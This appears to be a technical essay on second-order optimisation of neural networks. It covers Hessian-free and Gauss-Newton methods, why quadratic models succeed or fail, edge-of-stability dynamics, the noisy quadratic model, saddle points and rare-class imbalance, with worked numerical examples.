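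The best approximation also depends on the batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers at each batch size on the speedrun's model. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's, although the two methods use much the same curvature information. They also proved that such reversals can happen on a noisy quadratic in two dimensions, where SGD beats Newton's method with small batches and loses to it with large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum.

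To find where large batches do harm, Dang and colleagues increased the batch size 16-fold partway through a Muon run and raised the learning rate fourfold, a common rule for such changes. This made the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates along the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions, as measured by the Gauss-Newton matrix after Muon's rescaling. For most of the run, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over the amount of data used in the next 1,024 small-batch updates. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%. A tiny number of steep directions therefore caused much of the extra loss, which may be why a more accurate curvature matrix helps so much when batches are large.

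Better use of curvature shortens training only if it saves more time than it adds. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) proposed FOAM, a form of SOAP that uses fewer resources, and compared optimisers on a 760M model. The table gives time and memory relative to AdamW.

| Optimiser | Validation loss | Time per update | Optimiser memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
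| Muon | 2.806 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

SOAP has the lowest loss but takes more than twice as long per update as AdamW. FOAM keeps most of the benefit while using about half the time and memory of SOAP. *Runtime-Orchestrated Second-Order Optimization for Scalable LLM Training* (2026) also addresses SOAP's time and memory use, by moving its matrices off the GPU and updating them in the background.

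Even Muon's smaller overhead can change which optimiser wins. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests with equal data, on two language models and two image classifiers. When compared by training time, AdamW won on the language models, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the run. These models were small, and a standard implementation of Muon is relatively slow on them. The overhead should matter less with large batches, where computing the gradient takes up a larger share of the time for each update.

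## How accurate is the quadratic model while a network trains?

Martens and Sutskever plotted the quadratic model and the true loss over one CG run of about 100 steps on a deep autoencoder. Every CG step lowers the quadratic, but the true loss falls only at first, then levels off and rises. They chose this run as a typical example and don't report how often the loss rises this way. They observed more generally that the loss can reach its lowest value long before the quadratic levels off enough to end the run.

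When conjugate gradient (CG) starts from zero, each step makes the update longer, and later steps tend to follow directions of low curvature. Both effects move the weights further from the point where the quadratic model was built. Martens and Sutskever note that the model loses accuracy even while the loss is still improving. So for part of the CG run, the model still leads to better weights but overstates the improvement.

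Martens and Sutskever report that, for most sensible random starting weights, training tends to diverge rapidly if each update fully minimises the model without damping. The convergence theory for Newton's method applies only near a local minimum of the loss, where the steps are short compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. Early in training, the model's minimum often lies far outside the region where the model is accurate.

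A line search is a poor substitute for damping because it shortens an update by the same factor in every direction, including those where the full length would help. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), Martens reports that full-length damped updates made much more progress than undamped updates rescaled by the best possible factor. The quadratic model's accuracy therefore varies greatly with direction. It may be accurate over a long distance in one direction and over almost none in another, which is also why recurrent networks needed heavier damping.

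### Why G beats the Hessian

Martens got better updates from the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, than from the exact Hessian, H, even where H had no negative curvature. G leaves out part of the curvature, so this suggests that the quality of the updates depends on more than the accuracy of the Taylor expansion. He published no figures for this comparison, but he lists others who found that G works much better in practice, including Schraudolph, and Vinyals and Povey. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) likewise attributes the choice of G to its better behaviour during learning, not to savings in computation.

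The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two training cases, both with input 1, whose targets are 4 and 0. Both weights are 1, so the output is 1, the errors are −3 and 1, and the average loss is 2.5. Every entry of G is 1. The term that G drops adds the average error, −1, to the off-diagonal entries, so H is the identity matrix and the curvature is 1 in every direction.

The exact Newton step raises both weights by 1, which changes the output to 4 and raises the average loss to 4. The shortest step to the minimum of the model with G raises both weights by 0.5 and lowers the loss to 2.03. The lowest possible loss is 2. The table compares the two models when both weights rise by t.

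| t | True loss | Model with H | Model with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.312 | 2.310 | 2.320 |
| 0.5 | 2.031 | 1.750 | 2.000 |
| 1.0 | 4.000 | 1.500 | 2.500 |

H gives the better prediction for a short move and G for a long one. The true loss is

2.5 − 2t + t² + 2t³ + ½t⁴.

The model with H gets the t² term exactly right but omits the last two terms, which make the loss rise. The model with G uses 2t² instead of t², and the extra t² partly compensates for the missing terms. From t = 0.24 onwards, the model with G is closer to the true loss. An optimiser needs a model that is accurate where the step ends, which is not always the one that is most accurate where the step begins.

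This one tiny example doesn't prove that large networks behave in the same way. But we can use it to test Martens's explanations, which he labels as speculation in the latest version of *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*.

One explanation is that negative curvature cancels some of the positive curvature when H is averaged over the training cases. Along the direction that raises both weights, the two cases have curvatures of −2 and 6 under H, which average 2, while both have a curvature of 4 under G. Martens argues that negative curvature is less trustworthy over long distances, because a loss that is bounded below cannot curve downwards for ever. Cancellation by this unreliable curvature would explain why G can work better than H even when H has no negative curvature overall, since single cases may still contribute some.

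Martens also argues that the dropped term changes quickly. It depends on the slope of the loss with respect to each unit's output, and that slope can change sign as the weights move. In the example, the average error is −1 at the start, reaches zero at t = 0.41 and is positive after that. The exact Newton step uses the term's starting value, but the term changes sign before the step ends. The part of the curvature that G keeps is never negative.

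A related suggestion is that G is more conservative, because it tends to give higher curvatures and so shorter steps. This can't be the whole explanation, and Martens acknowledges that G also misses some positive curvature. If we keep only the case with target 0, the curvature along the same direction is 6 under H and 4 under G. Minimising the model with H lowers both weights by 0.33 and leaves a loss of 0.10. Minimising it with G lowers both by 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.03, so G does better here by taking the longer step.

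G should also be easier to estimate from a sample. In the example with two cases, a mini-batch of one case would give a curvature of −2 or 6 under H, but 4 under G whichever case was drawn. If this is the main reason for G's success, its advantage over H should shrink as the curvature mini-batch grows. Nobody can check this against Martens's runs without published figures.

Martens and Sutskever found another property that H lacks. If the gradient and curvature come from the same cases, the model with G can never predict a fall in the loss of more than the average of

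½∇Lᵀ H_L⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L and H_L are the slopes and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. This limit depends only on the network's current predictions. For squared error it equals the current loss, which is why the model never predicts a loss below zero. For cross-entropy it is much looser. With two possible answers and a score of −4 for the right one relative to the wrong one, the loss is about 4 but the limit is about 27. G therefore offers less protection when the network is confidently wrong.

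In the latest version of the paper, Martens adds that H and G coincide for networks of ReLU units wherever H exists, because each unit is linear on either side of zero. This can't be right for networks with more than one layer of weights. If the hidden unit of the two-weight network is a ReLU, the output is the same as before while the unit's input is positive. H and G still differ there, because the output contains the product of the two weights.

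G can also be interpreted as penalising updates in proportion to how much they change the network's predictions, rather than as an imperfect approximation of H. For the standard losses, G equals the Fisher matrix F, and ½pᵀFp is approximately the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the update p. Martens objects that this interpretation gives no obvious reason why such an update should reduce the loss more than a gradient step does. He prefers to see G as defining a quadratic model that stays accurate over longer distances than a linear one.

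Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix G while two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the two values stayed very close. G's advantage over the Hessian therefore probably comes from directions of lower curvature, where a small difference in curvature can greatly change the step length.

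### The bias from mini-batches

A model built from a mini-batch has a further error, which would remain even if the loss were exactly quadratic. For any update chosen in advance, the mini-batch model is right on average. HF, however, overfits the mini-batch by choosing the update that minimises this particular model. If M_B is the model from a random mini-batch and M is the model from all the data, then

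E[min M_B(p)] ≤ min M(p),

where E is the average over mini-batches. The predicted fall in the loss is too large on average. Repeating the procedure with new mini-batches does not remove this bias, though larger mini-batches reduce it.

Suppose the loss has a downhill slope of 10 and a curvature of 10 along each of two directions. The best update is (1, 1), which lowers the loss by 10. Now suppose half the training cases have curvatures of 20 and 0 along the two directions, and the other half have 0 and 20. A mini-batch of one case gives a curvature estimate of either (20, 0) or (0, 20). The average of these estimates is correct, but each estimate has no curvature along one of the directions.

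With the full gradient, a mini-batch of the first kind and λ = 1, the update is about (0.48, 10). The undamped mini-batch model predicts that the loss will fall by 102, but the loss rises by 396. The first component of the update is less than half as long as it should be, and the second is ten times too long. Martens and Sutskever explain that an update can be too short because a small mini-batch overstates the curvature contributed by the cases it includes. Averaging divides their total by the number of cases in the mini-batch, which is smaller than the number in the full training set.

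Real mini-batches are much larger, but real networks also have many more weights. The matrix G from a mini-batch has curvature in at most as many directions as the number of examples times the number of outputs. For a classifier with ten classes and a mini-batch of 1,000 images, this limit is 10,000 directions. If the network has a million weights, G has no curvature in at least 99% of the directions, and only damping limits the movement there.

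This also affects the rule for adjusting λ. If HF measures the fall in the loss on the mini-batch that produced the model, the reduction ratio can be close to 1 while the loss on the rest of the data rises. Martens and Sutskever therefore suggest tuning the damping to aim for a smaller fall in the total loss, in proportion to the mini-batch's share of the training set, rather than a fixed fraction of the fall that the mini-batch model predicts. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) is about correcting the bias.

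### The edge of stability

The clearest measurements of the quadratic model's accuracy over a long run come from gradient descent on the full training set. On a fixed quadratic, gradient descent with step size η diverges once the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. This happens on the valley q when the step size is above 0.02. With η = 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 210, each step reverses the error's sign and makes it 10% larger, so after 100 steps the error is almost 14,000 times as large.

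Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while networks trained. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. With a step size of η = 0.01, it rose to 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic model predicts. For about 215 steps these oscillations were too small to matter, and then the loss jumped.

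After this point the quadratic model predicts divergence, but the network kept learning. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η for the rest of the run. The loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

The same pattern appeared with eleven architectures and two loss functions on the small CIFAR-10 task, and with a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. With momentum, the sharpness settled at the value given by the theory of quadratics. For ordinary momentum with coefficient γ and step size η, this is (2 + 2γ)/η, or 3.8/η when γ is 0.9. Reducing the step size partway through a run made the sharpness rise again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

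Avoiding the edge would make training much slower. The sharpness of a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that gradient descent takes with infinitely small steps. Staying below the threshold on that path would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, the network trained in 329 steps.

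Cohen and colleagues also tested the quadratic model directly. At six points in a run, they computed the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss at the current weights, then continued gradient descent on this fixed expansion instead of the real loss. The two loss curves almost overlapped at the three points before the edge of stability. At the three points after it, the loss on the expansion quickly diverged while the real loss kept falling. The results were similar for squared error and cross-entropy.

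This is strong evidence that a quadratic cannot describe gradient descent at the edge of stability, but weaker evidence about HF. The frozen quadratic blows up because gradient descent's steps are too long in the steepest directions. CG adapts its steps to the curvature and would move towards the lowest point in those directions, so the test by Cohen and colleagues does not show that the quadratic's minimum is a bad place to move to. They also raise the possibility that the expansion would be accurate if one ignored certain directions.

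The pattern is less regular with mini-batches. Training with large mini-batches resembled full gradient descent, but with smaller ones the sharpness stayed lower and did not always settle at a fixed level. SGD still seemed to adjust to its settings. In a run with 32 images per mini-batch, some updates raised the average loss and others lowered it. At the same weights, updates with 16 images would consistently have raised it, while updates with 64 would consistently have lowered it.

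### How gradient descent stays stable

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the oscillations do not grow for ever. The explanation needs the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes as the weights move. A function of two variables shows the mechanism:

f(x, s) = ½sx² − 50s.

The curvature along x is s, so s plays the part of the sharpness. Near x = 0, the quadratic model treats this curvature as fixed. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 follows the rules

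x ← (1 − 0.01s)x and s ← s + 0.01(50 − ½x²).

The run then goes through a cycle of four stages:

1. While x is small, s rises by 0.5 per step.
2. Once s passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. Once x is larger than 10 in size, ½x² exceeds 50 and s begins to fall. At x = 20, it falls by 1.5 per step.
4. Once s is below 200, x shrinks again and the cycle restarts.

The oscillation itself pushes the weights towards lower curvature. In a network, let x be the displacement along the steepest direction, S the sharpness and y the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues derive the approximate rules

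x ← −(1 + ηy)x and y ← y + η(a − ½bx²).

The number a measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness S, and b is the squared length of the gradient of S. The two forces balance when x² = 2a/b. Gradient descent then behaves roughly as though it were minimising the loss while keeping S at or below 2/η. It can still move freely in almost every other direction, so the loss keeps falling.

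A more detailed version of these rules closely predicted the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer trained with squared error. The theory assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time, and the dynamics looked much more chaotic when several were. It also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. In some experiments, especially with logistic loss, the third-order expansion was not accurate enough, and Damian and colleagues had to use a more general set of rules.

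Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplified the problem by averaging out the oscillations. If the weights alternate between two points at a distance x on either side of a centre, the average of the two gradients is approximately

∇L + ½x²∇S,

with both terms evaluated at the centre. The centre therefore moves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness. From this idea they derived a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path of the weights. It accurately predicted the long-run loss curves of several practical architectures, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, even though the measured loss jumps up and down.

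Their derivation is informal and covers only training on the full dataset. Rigorous results exist for simpler functions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), and proved why, over a large region, gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Theoretical work has continued with *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). When Cohen, Damian and colleagues wrote, no one had yet explained why networks sharpen in the first place.

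### Good steps and good runs

If the quadratic model were a reliable guide to a whole run, adjusting the step size to the current curvature should speed up training. Suppose the curvature never exceeds S. A gradient step of size η then lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ½ηS)|g|².

This guaranteed fall is largest when η = 1/S, a rule that textbooks and early papers on neural networks often treat as ideal.

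Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on their tanh network, measuring the sharpness again at each step. The rule did clearly worse than a fixed step size of 1/S₀, where S₀ is the sharpness at the start of training. As the sharpness rose, the rule reduced the step size, so the loss fell at every step but only slowly. The fixed step size soon became too large for the local quadratic and often raised the loss, yet it reduced the loss faster overall. Replacing the 1 with 1.9 in both formulas gave the same result. They tested only one network, trained on all its data at once, so the result is a counterexample to the rule but doesn't show how often the rule fails.

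The mechanism behind the edge of stability suggests why a larger step can help later in training. The larger step keeps the weights in regions of lower curvature, where long steps remain possible, whereas the adaptive rule lets the curvature rise and then has to take shorter steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that adaptive optimisers also move the weights towards regions of lower curvature. They call this effect "acceleration via regularization" and say it explains experiments by Roulet and colleagues from 2024.

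HF shows a similar conflict between single updates and the whole run. Stopping CG at the first rise in the loss sped up early training but led to worse final results. Martens and Sutskever observed more generally that the damping schemes that immediately reduced the loss the most did not always lead to the best final result.

HF probably doesn't stabilise itself the way gradient descent does. Damping shortens the move along every direction, so a full update approaches the minimum of the undamped quadratic without crossing it. Without regular oscillations, Damian and colleagues' mechanism would not lower the sharpness, which might then keep rising, as it does when gradient descent takes very small steps. None of these studies measured sharpness during HF training.

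Curvature can change a lot during training. In the VGG network it rose about 350-fold along the path of infinitely small steps, so a quadratic fixed at the starting weights would have been useless by the end. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpening was stronger in deeper networks and with more training data, and weaker in wider networks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually fell again at the end of training. For a two-class classifier, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, which drops from 0.09 to about 0.01 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

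A quadratic can still produce a good update, because HF builds a new model for each update and that model only has to be accurate over a single damped step. To predict the whole path, a model would also have to describe how the curvature changes, which requires third derivatives that neither G nor H contains.

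## Is curvature what makes deep networks hard to train?

The view that quadratic models capture much of what makes training hard can mean three different things:

- Minimising one local quadratic after another gives good updates.
- First-order training is slow because the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.
- A single, fixed quadratic predicts how training behaves.

All three hold for the valley q, but not all of them hold for a loss with just one weight, f(w) = ¼w⁴. Its slope is w³ and its curvature is 3w², so a Newton step takes w to ⅔w. From w = 1, Newton's method brings w below 0.01 in 12 updates. Gradient descent with a step size of 1/3, which makes the same first step, needs about 15,000. It slows down because the curvature falls 10,000-fold on the way to the minimum, which no fixed quadratic would capture. Uneven curvature can't be the reason, because there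 is only one direction. So rebuilding the quadratic can save many updates even where no direction is steeper than another.

### Uneven curvature in a linear autoencoder

Grosse illustrates uneven curvature with a linear autoencoder. The encoder multiplies a 20-dimensional input by a matrix to get a code of 10 numbers, and the decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Without the penalty, the encoder could rotate the code by any angle without changing the loss, as long as the decoder undid the rotation. With the penalty, the loss depends on the rotation because the penalty is slightly heavier on some code units than on others. At the lowest loss, each code unit holds one principal component (one of the directions in which the data varies most), and the components are in order of variance.

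Gradient descent quickly brings the loss close to its minimum but takes far longer to find the right rotation. At the minimum, Grosse measures a curvature of 1.36 along the direction that rescales all the weights and 0.00042 along the direction that rotates the first two code units. The ratio is about 3,240, so κ is at least that large. If these two directions didn't interact with any others, a step size of 1/1.36 would remove an error in scale in one step. With the same step size, each step would remove only 0.03% of an error in rotation, so reducing that error a thousandfold would take about 22,400 steps.

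The rotation has so little curvature because it doesn't affect the reconstruction. All of its curvature comes from the small difference between the penalties on the two code units. With Grosse's settings, even a quarter-turn, which swaps the two components, raises the loss by only about 0.0008.

Whether this counts as a training difficulty depends on the aim. Gradient descent gets close to the minimum loss before it gets the rotation right, which is enough for someone who only wants a low loss. Grosse warns that shallow directions may be unimportant, or even harmful if they lead to overfitting. But the slow direction matters to someone who wants to use the code itself. Grosse suspects something similar might explain why image classifiers need higher learning rates early in training than good training accuracy alone would require.

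### Do shallow directions carry the progress?

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that during SGD training, the gradient soon lay mostly within the Hessian's few directions of highest curvature, about as many as there were classes in the data. These directions changed little over long periods, and the paper suggested that learning might happen mostly within them. This seemed to conflict with the idea that uneven curvature is what slows training, because in that case most of the remaining progress should lie in the directions of low curvature.

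However, the gradient can point mostly in a direction that offers little lasting progress. Suppose that training on the valley q has reached the valley floor at (0, 1), and that mini-batch noise keeps pushing x2 about 0.05 away from its best value. The slope across the valley is then 5 and the slope along it is 1, so the gradient points almost straight across. Yet the error across the valley adds only 0.125 to the loss, compared with 0.5 for the error along it. Steps across the valley only undo the latest disturbance. With exact gradients and a small step size, x2 would settle and the gradient would then point along the valley.

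Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) measured the effect of each part of the gradient separately. On average, steps along the steepest directions raised the loss or hardly changed it, while steps along the rest consistently lowered it. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks with SGD and then switched to using only part of each update. The training loss stopped falling when the updates kept only the steepest directions, but fell just as it did under ordinary SGD when those directions were removed.

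The steep directions still matter for stability. When the same paper left them out from the start, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy was often as good as SGD's or better, but runs with larger learning rates frequently diverged. *BSFA* (2025) likewise found that updates in the steep directions mainly affected stability, while progress in training came from updates in the other directions.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports an apparently conflicting result, in which SGD made no progress when confined to a "bulk" of directions. But the paper sorts directions by how the final weights depend on the initial ones, not by curvature, so its bulk is a different set.

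These experiments support the claim about uneven curvature more directly than update counts do, because they show where the loss falls. They don't measure how much faster training would be if every direction had the same curvature.

### The noisy quadratic model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, tested how much of training a single quadratic can reproduce. In their noisy quadratic model, the loss is

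L(w) = ½ Σ_i h_i w_i²,

where h_i is the curvature along direction i. The gradient along that direction carries noise with variance c_i/B, where B is the batch size. SGD with step size α then follows the rule

w_i ← (1 − αh_i)w_i + α√(c_i/B)·ε_i,

where ε_i is a new random number at every update, with mean 0 and variance 1. After t updates, the expected loss along direction i is

(1 − αh_i)^{2t} ℓ_i + [1 − (1 − αh_i)^{2t}] · αc_i / [2B(2 − αh_i)],

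where ℓ_i is the starting loss along that direction. The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second rises to a floor that the noise sets. Within limits, a larger step size makes the first term shrink faster but raises the floor. A larger batch lowers the floor.

Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 directions with curvatures h_i = 1/i, so κ = 10,000. These resemble the curvatures they estimated for a small convolutional network. They also set c_i = h_i, since theory suggests that gradient noise roughly matches curvature. The formula then gives roughly the following numbers of updates to reduce the loss from 4.9 to 0.01 with the best fixed step size. The last column is for updates that divide each slope by its curvature, as Newton's method does.

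| Batch size | Updates, plain SGD | Updates, curvature corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| 500,000 | 6,700 | 1 |

Gradient noise is another possible explanation for slow training, and the table shows why its effect is hard to separate from that of curvature. At a batch size of 1, correcting for curvature cuts the number of updates by a factor of five. Increasing the batch size to 500,000 without that correction cuts it by a factor of 900. With both changes, training takes a single update.

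The model also reproduces Shallue and colleagues' finding that momentum helps with large batches but does no more than a higher learning rate would with small ones. Averaging the weights over recent updates should help more with small batches than with large ones, because it mainly reduces noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on convolutional networks for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a two-layer transformer trained on text. They tuned every optimiser separately at each batch size, with at least 100 trials. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size on every task. Momentum again helped only at large batch sizes. In tests on two of the networks, the best learning rates and the effect of weight averaging also matched the model's predictions.

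Other predictions held only in part. Adam and K-FAC should have needed fewer updates than SGD even with the smallest batches, but they did so only on some tasks. Momentum should have become less useful once a preconditioner corrected the curvature, but it did so only in some cases. On ResNet32, a deeper convolutional network, the gaps between optimisers became much smaller when Zhang and colleagues measured training accuracy instead of validation accuracy. The assumption that noise matches curvature was close for a small convolutional network but only moderately accurate for the transformer.

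The model therefore predicts which optimisers gain from larger batches, but not how many updates a particular network needs. It may work partly because the range of curvatures can be fairly stable. In a ResNet8 run, the curvatures estimated with K-FAC hardly changed after the first 200 updates, though their directions could still have rotated. A fixed quadratic also predicts divergence at the edge of stability, where real networks continue to learn.

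Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, used the idea to forecast the test losses of language models. They assumed that the curvature, noise and starting loss along each direction fall off as powers of i. A model with N weights can train only the N steepest directions, and the others add a fixed amount to its loss. Li and Maddison fitted seven parameters to small training runs, then predicted the losses of runs that used up to about 1,000 times as much computation, on models with up to 2 billion weights.

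Their average prediction error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, on a scale similar to squared error. The error was 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the Chinchilla formula, a standard rule that uses only the number of weights and tokens. When the batch size varied, which the formula can't account for, their error was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the formula's was 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. On a second, smaller set of models, their advantage was slight.

This is strong evidence that a fixed quadratic can predict the outcome of training, but Li and Maddison inferred the curvatures from losses rather than measuring them. They trained the networks with Adam, whereas their model describes SGD, so the fitted quadratic presumably includes some of the effect of Adam's rescaling. At small batch sizes, they had to let the model's step size change with the size of the weights to reproduce the effect of a normalisation step inside the network. The predictions were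 more sensitive to the learning rate than the real networks were.

### Saddle points

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that the main obstacle is saddle points, not bad local minima. At a local minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, 100 directions would all curve upwards about once in 10³⁰ cases. Curvatures in a network aren't independent, but theory for random functions also suggests that a point with zero gradient and high loss is almost certainly a saddle.

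Dauphin and colleagues looked for points with zero gradient in small networks trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Points with higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures.

Newton's method handles saddle points badly. The network with two weights and a target of 4 has a saddle point at (0, 0). From (0.1, 0.1), the downhill direction leads away from it, but the curvature along (1, 1) is −3.97. Newton's method divides the gradient by this negative curvature, which reverses the step and lands almost exactly on the saddle point. Dauphin and colleagues proposed a "saddle-free" Newton method that divides by the absolute value of the curvature instead. From the same start, this method moves to about (0.2, 0.2), which doubles the distance from the saddle point.

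On the deep MNIST autoencoder, SGD stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching to the saddle-free method reduced it to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for HF. SGD also stalled on a recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time. The saddle-free method made clear progress from the point where SGD stalled, while a damped truncated Newton method had little success.

The recurrent network result is better evidence, since both methods used curvature to continue from a point where SGD had stalled. But negative curvature wasn't the only thing they treated differently, because the saddle-free version also used the actual loss to choose its damping within a Krylov subspace. The autoencoder result is weaker evidence. Sutskever and colleagues had already reached 0.73 on that task using SGD with momentum, so the stall at 1.0 was not a barrier to first-order methods in general.

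HF's success is also evidence that negative curvature isn't the main obstacle. Dauphin and colleagues argue that truncated Newton methods can't escape saddle points if they ignore directions of negative curvature. G has no negative curvature, but an update based on it still moves downhill. From (0.1, 0.1), a Gauss-Newton update with λ = 1 takes both weights to about 0.49, well away from the saddle point.

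When saddle points do slow gradient descent, uneven curvature is often part of the reason. Suppose the steepest curvature is 100, the step size is 0.01 and the only downward curvature is −0.01. Each step increases the distance from the saddle point by 0.01%, so a hundredfold increase takes about 46,000 steps. The delay would be much shorter if the downward curvature were stronger. Grosse notes that large negative curvatures soon disappear during training, and that gradient descent generally escapes saddle points efficiently.

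Evidence from large models is still limited. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) reports strongly negative and strongly positive curvatures along random directions in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. But it estimates each curvature from the losses at three very close points and divides by the square of 0.0001, which multiplies any error in those losses by 100 million.

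### Rare words

In language data, rare words are a further source of difficulty. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and tracked the loss on common and rare words separately. SGD made little or no progress on the rare words, while Adam improved on all of them. Each rare word hardly affects the average loss, but together they make up a large part of the text.

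To test whether rarity was the cause, they added about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, each with only five images, by copying existing digits and marking them with a barcode in the corner. About half the images then belonged to these classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. On the original MNIST, both methods drove the loss to zero. A ResNet trained on parts of ImageNet showed the same contrast between balanced and unbalanced classes.

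The MNIST runs used the full training set for every gradient, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, as we would expect if their rarity were the problem.

Rare classes may cause uneven curvature more than they offer a separate explanation for why training is hard. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½ Σ_k π_k w_k², where π_k is both the frequency of class k and the curvature along w_k. In language, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so 10,000 words would give a condition number of about 10,000. Apart from the overall scale, these are the same curvatures as in the noisy quadratic model.

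A quadratic built at the starting weights could miss this completely. For a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, Kunstner and colleagues show that the curvature is initially the same for every class. It becomes roughly proportional to p(1 − p)π_k once the classifier starts to assign examples correctly, where p is the probability it gives to the right class and π_k is the fraction of examples in class k. They also prove, in a simplified case, that under gradient descent with very small steps the loss on class k falls as 1/(π_k t), where t is the training time. On a fixed quadratic, the loss would fall exponentially.

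Fixing the problem doesn't require an accurate quadratic model either. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its slope, did about as well as Adam on unbalanced data. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that rare classes are the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they note that imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent can learn each one independently, so it fits every class quickly.

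### Starting weights and architecture

Poor starting weights plausibly explain many of the failures to train deep networks before 2010, since Sutskever and colleagues trained deep autoencoders with SGD after choosing the starting weights well. In the extreme case, a network whose weights all start at zero may be at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero.

Bad starting weights can also make the quadratic model itself inaccurate. Suppose a network multiplies its input of 1 by eight weights, and the target is 1. If every weight starts at 0.9, the smallest Gauss-Newton step that fits the linearised network raises each weight by 0.15, close to the 0.1 required. If every weight starts at 0.5, the output is only 0.004 and barely changes when any single weight does. The same method would raise each weight by about 16, when 0.5 would be enough. Damping has to shorten this step drastically, so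 the method can no longer reach the target in one or two updates.

Depth causes this problem here because the output is the product of all eight weights. Kunstner and colleagues list depth, poor signal propagation and vanishing gradients among the difficulties that may come from the architecture, in addition to those from the data. Changing the architecture or the starting weights also changes the curvature, so if the network then becomes easier to train, we can't tell whether uneven curvature was the obstacle.

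### What few updates can and can't show

Each HF update may contain 250 CG steps, and each of the 54 Gauss-Newton updates on a language model contained about 1,830 steps of Muon. Counting only the outer updates would make almost any method with a long inner loop look fast. For example, counting every 1,000 SGD updates on the autoencoders as one would reduce the total from 750,000 to 750, even though SGD uses no curvature information.

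Unlike this regrouping, the quadratic methods take their inner steps on a model built at one point, and the resulting move still lowers the true loss. This is good evidence that minimising successive quadratics gives good updates. It is weaker evidence that uneven curvature makes first-order training slow, because the ¼w⁴ example gives a large saving without uneven curvature. We can infer little from it about a single fixed quadratic, because these methods keep building new ones.

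Separating the explanations requires experiments that change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven curvature | Use the same starting weights and gradient batches, but correct the curvature only in chosen groups of directions | Most of the saving comes from correcting shallow directions relative to steep ones |
| Negative curvature | Use the same subspace and damping rule, and either ignore negative curvatures or take their absolute values | Only the version with absolute values gets past the stall |
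| Gradient noise | Train with full gradients | The gap between first- and second-order methods closes |
| Rare classes | Balance the classes but keep the amount of data and the network the same | The gap closes |
| Starting weights | Run every method from several kinds of starting weights | The gap appears only with poor ones |
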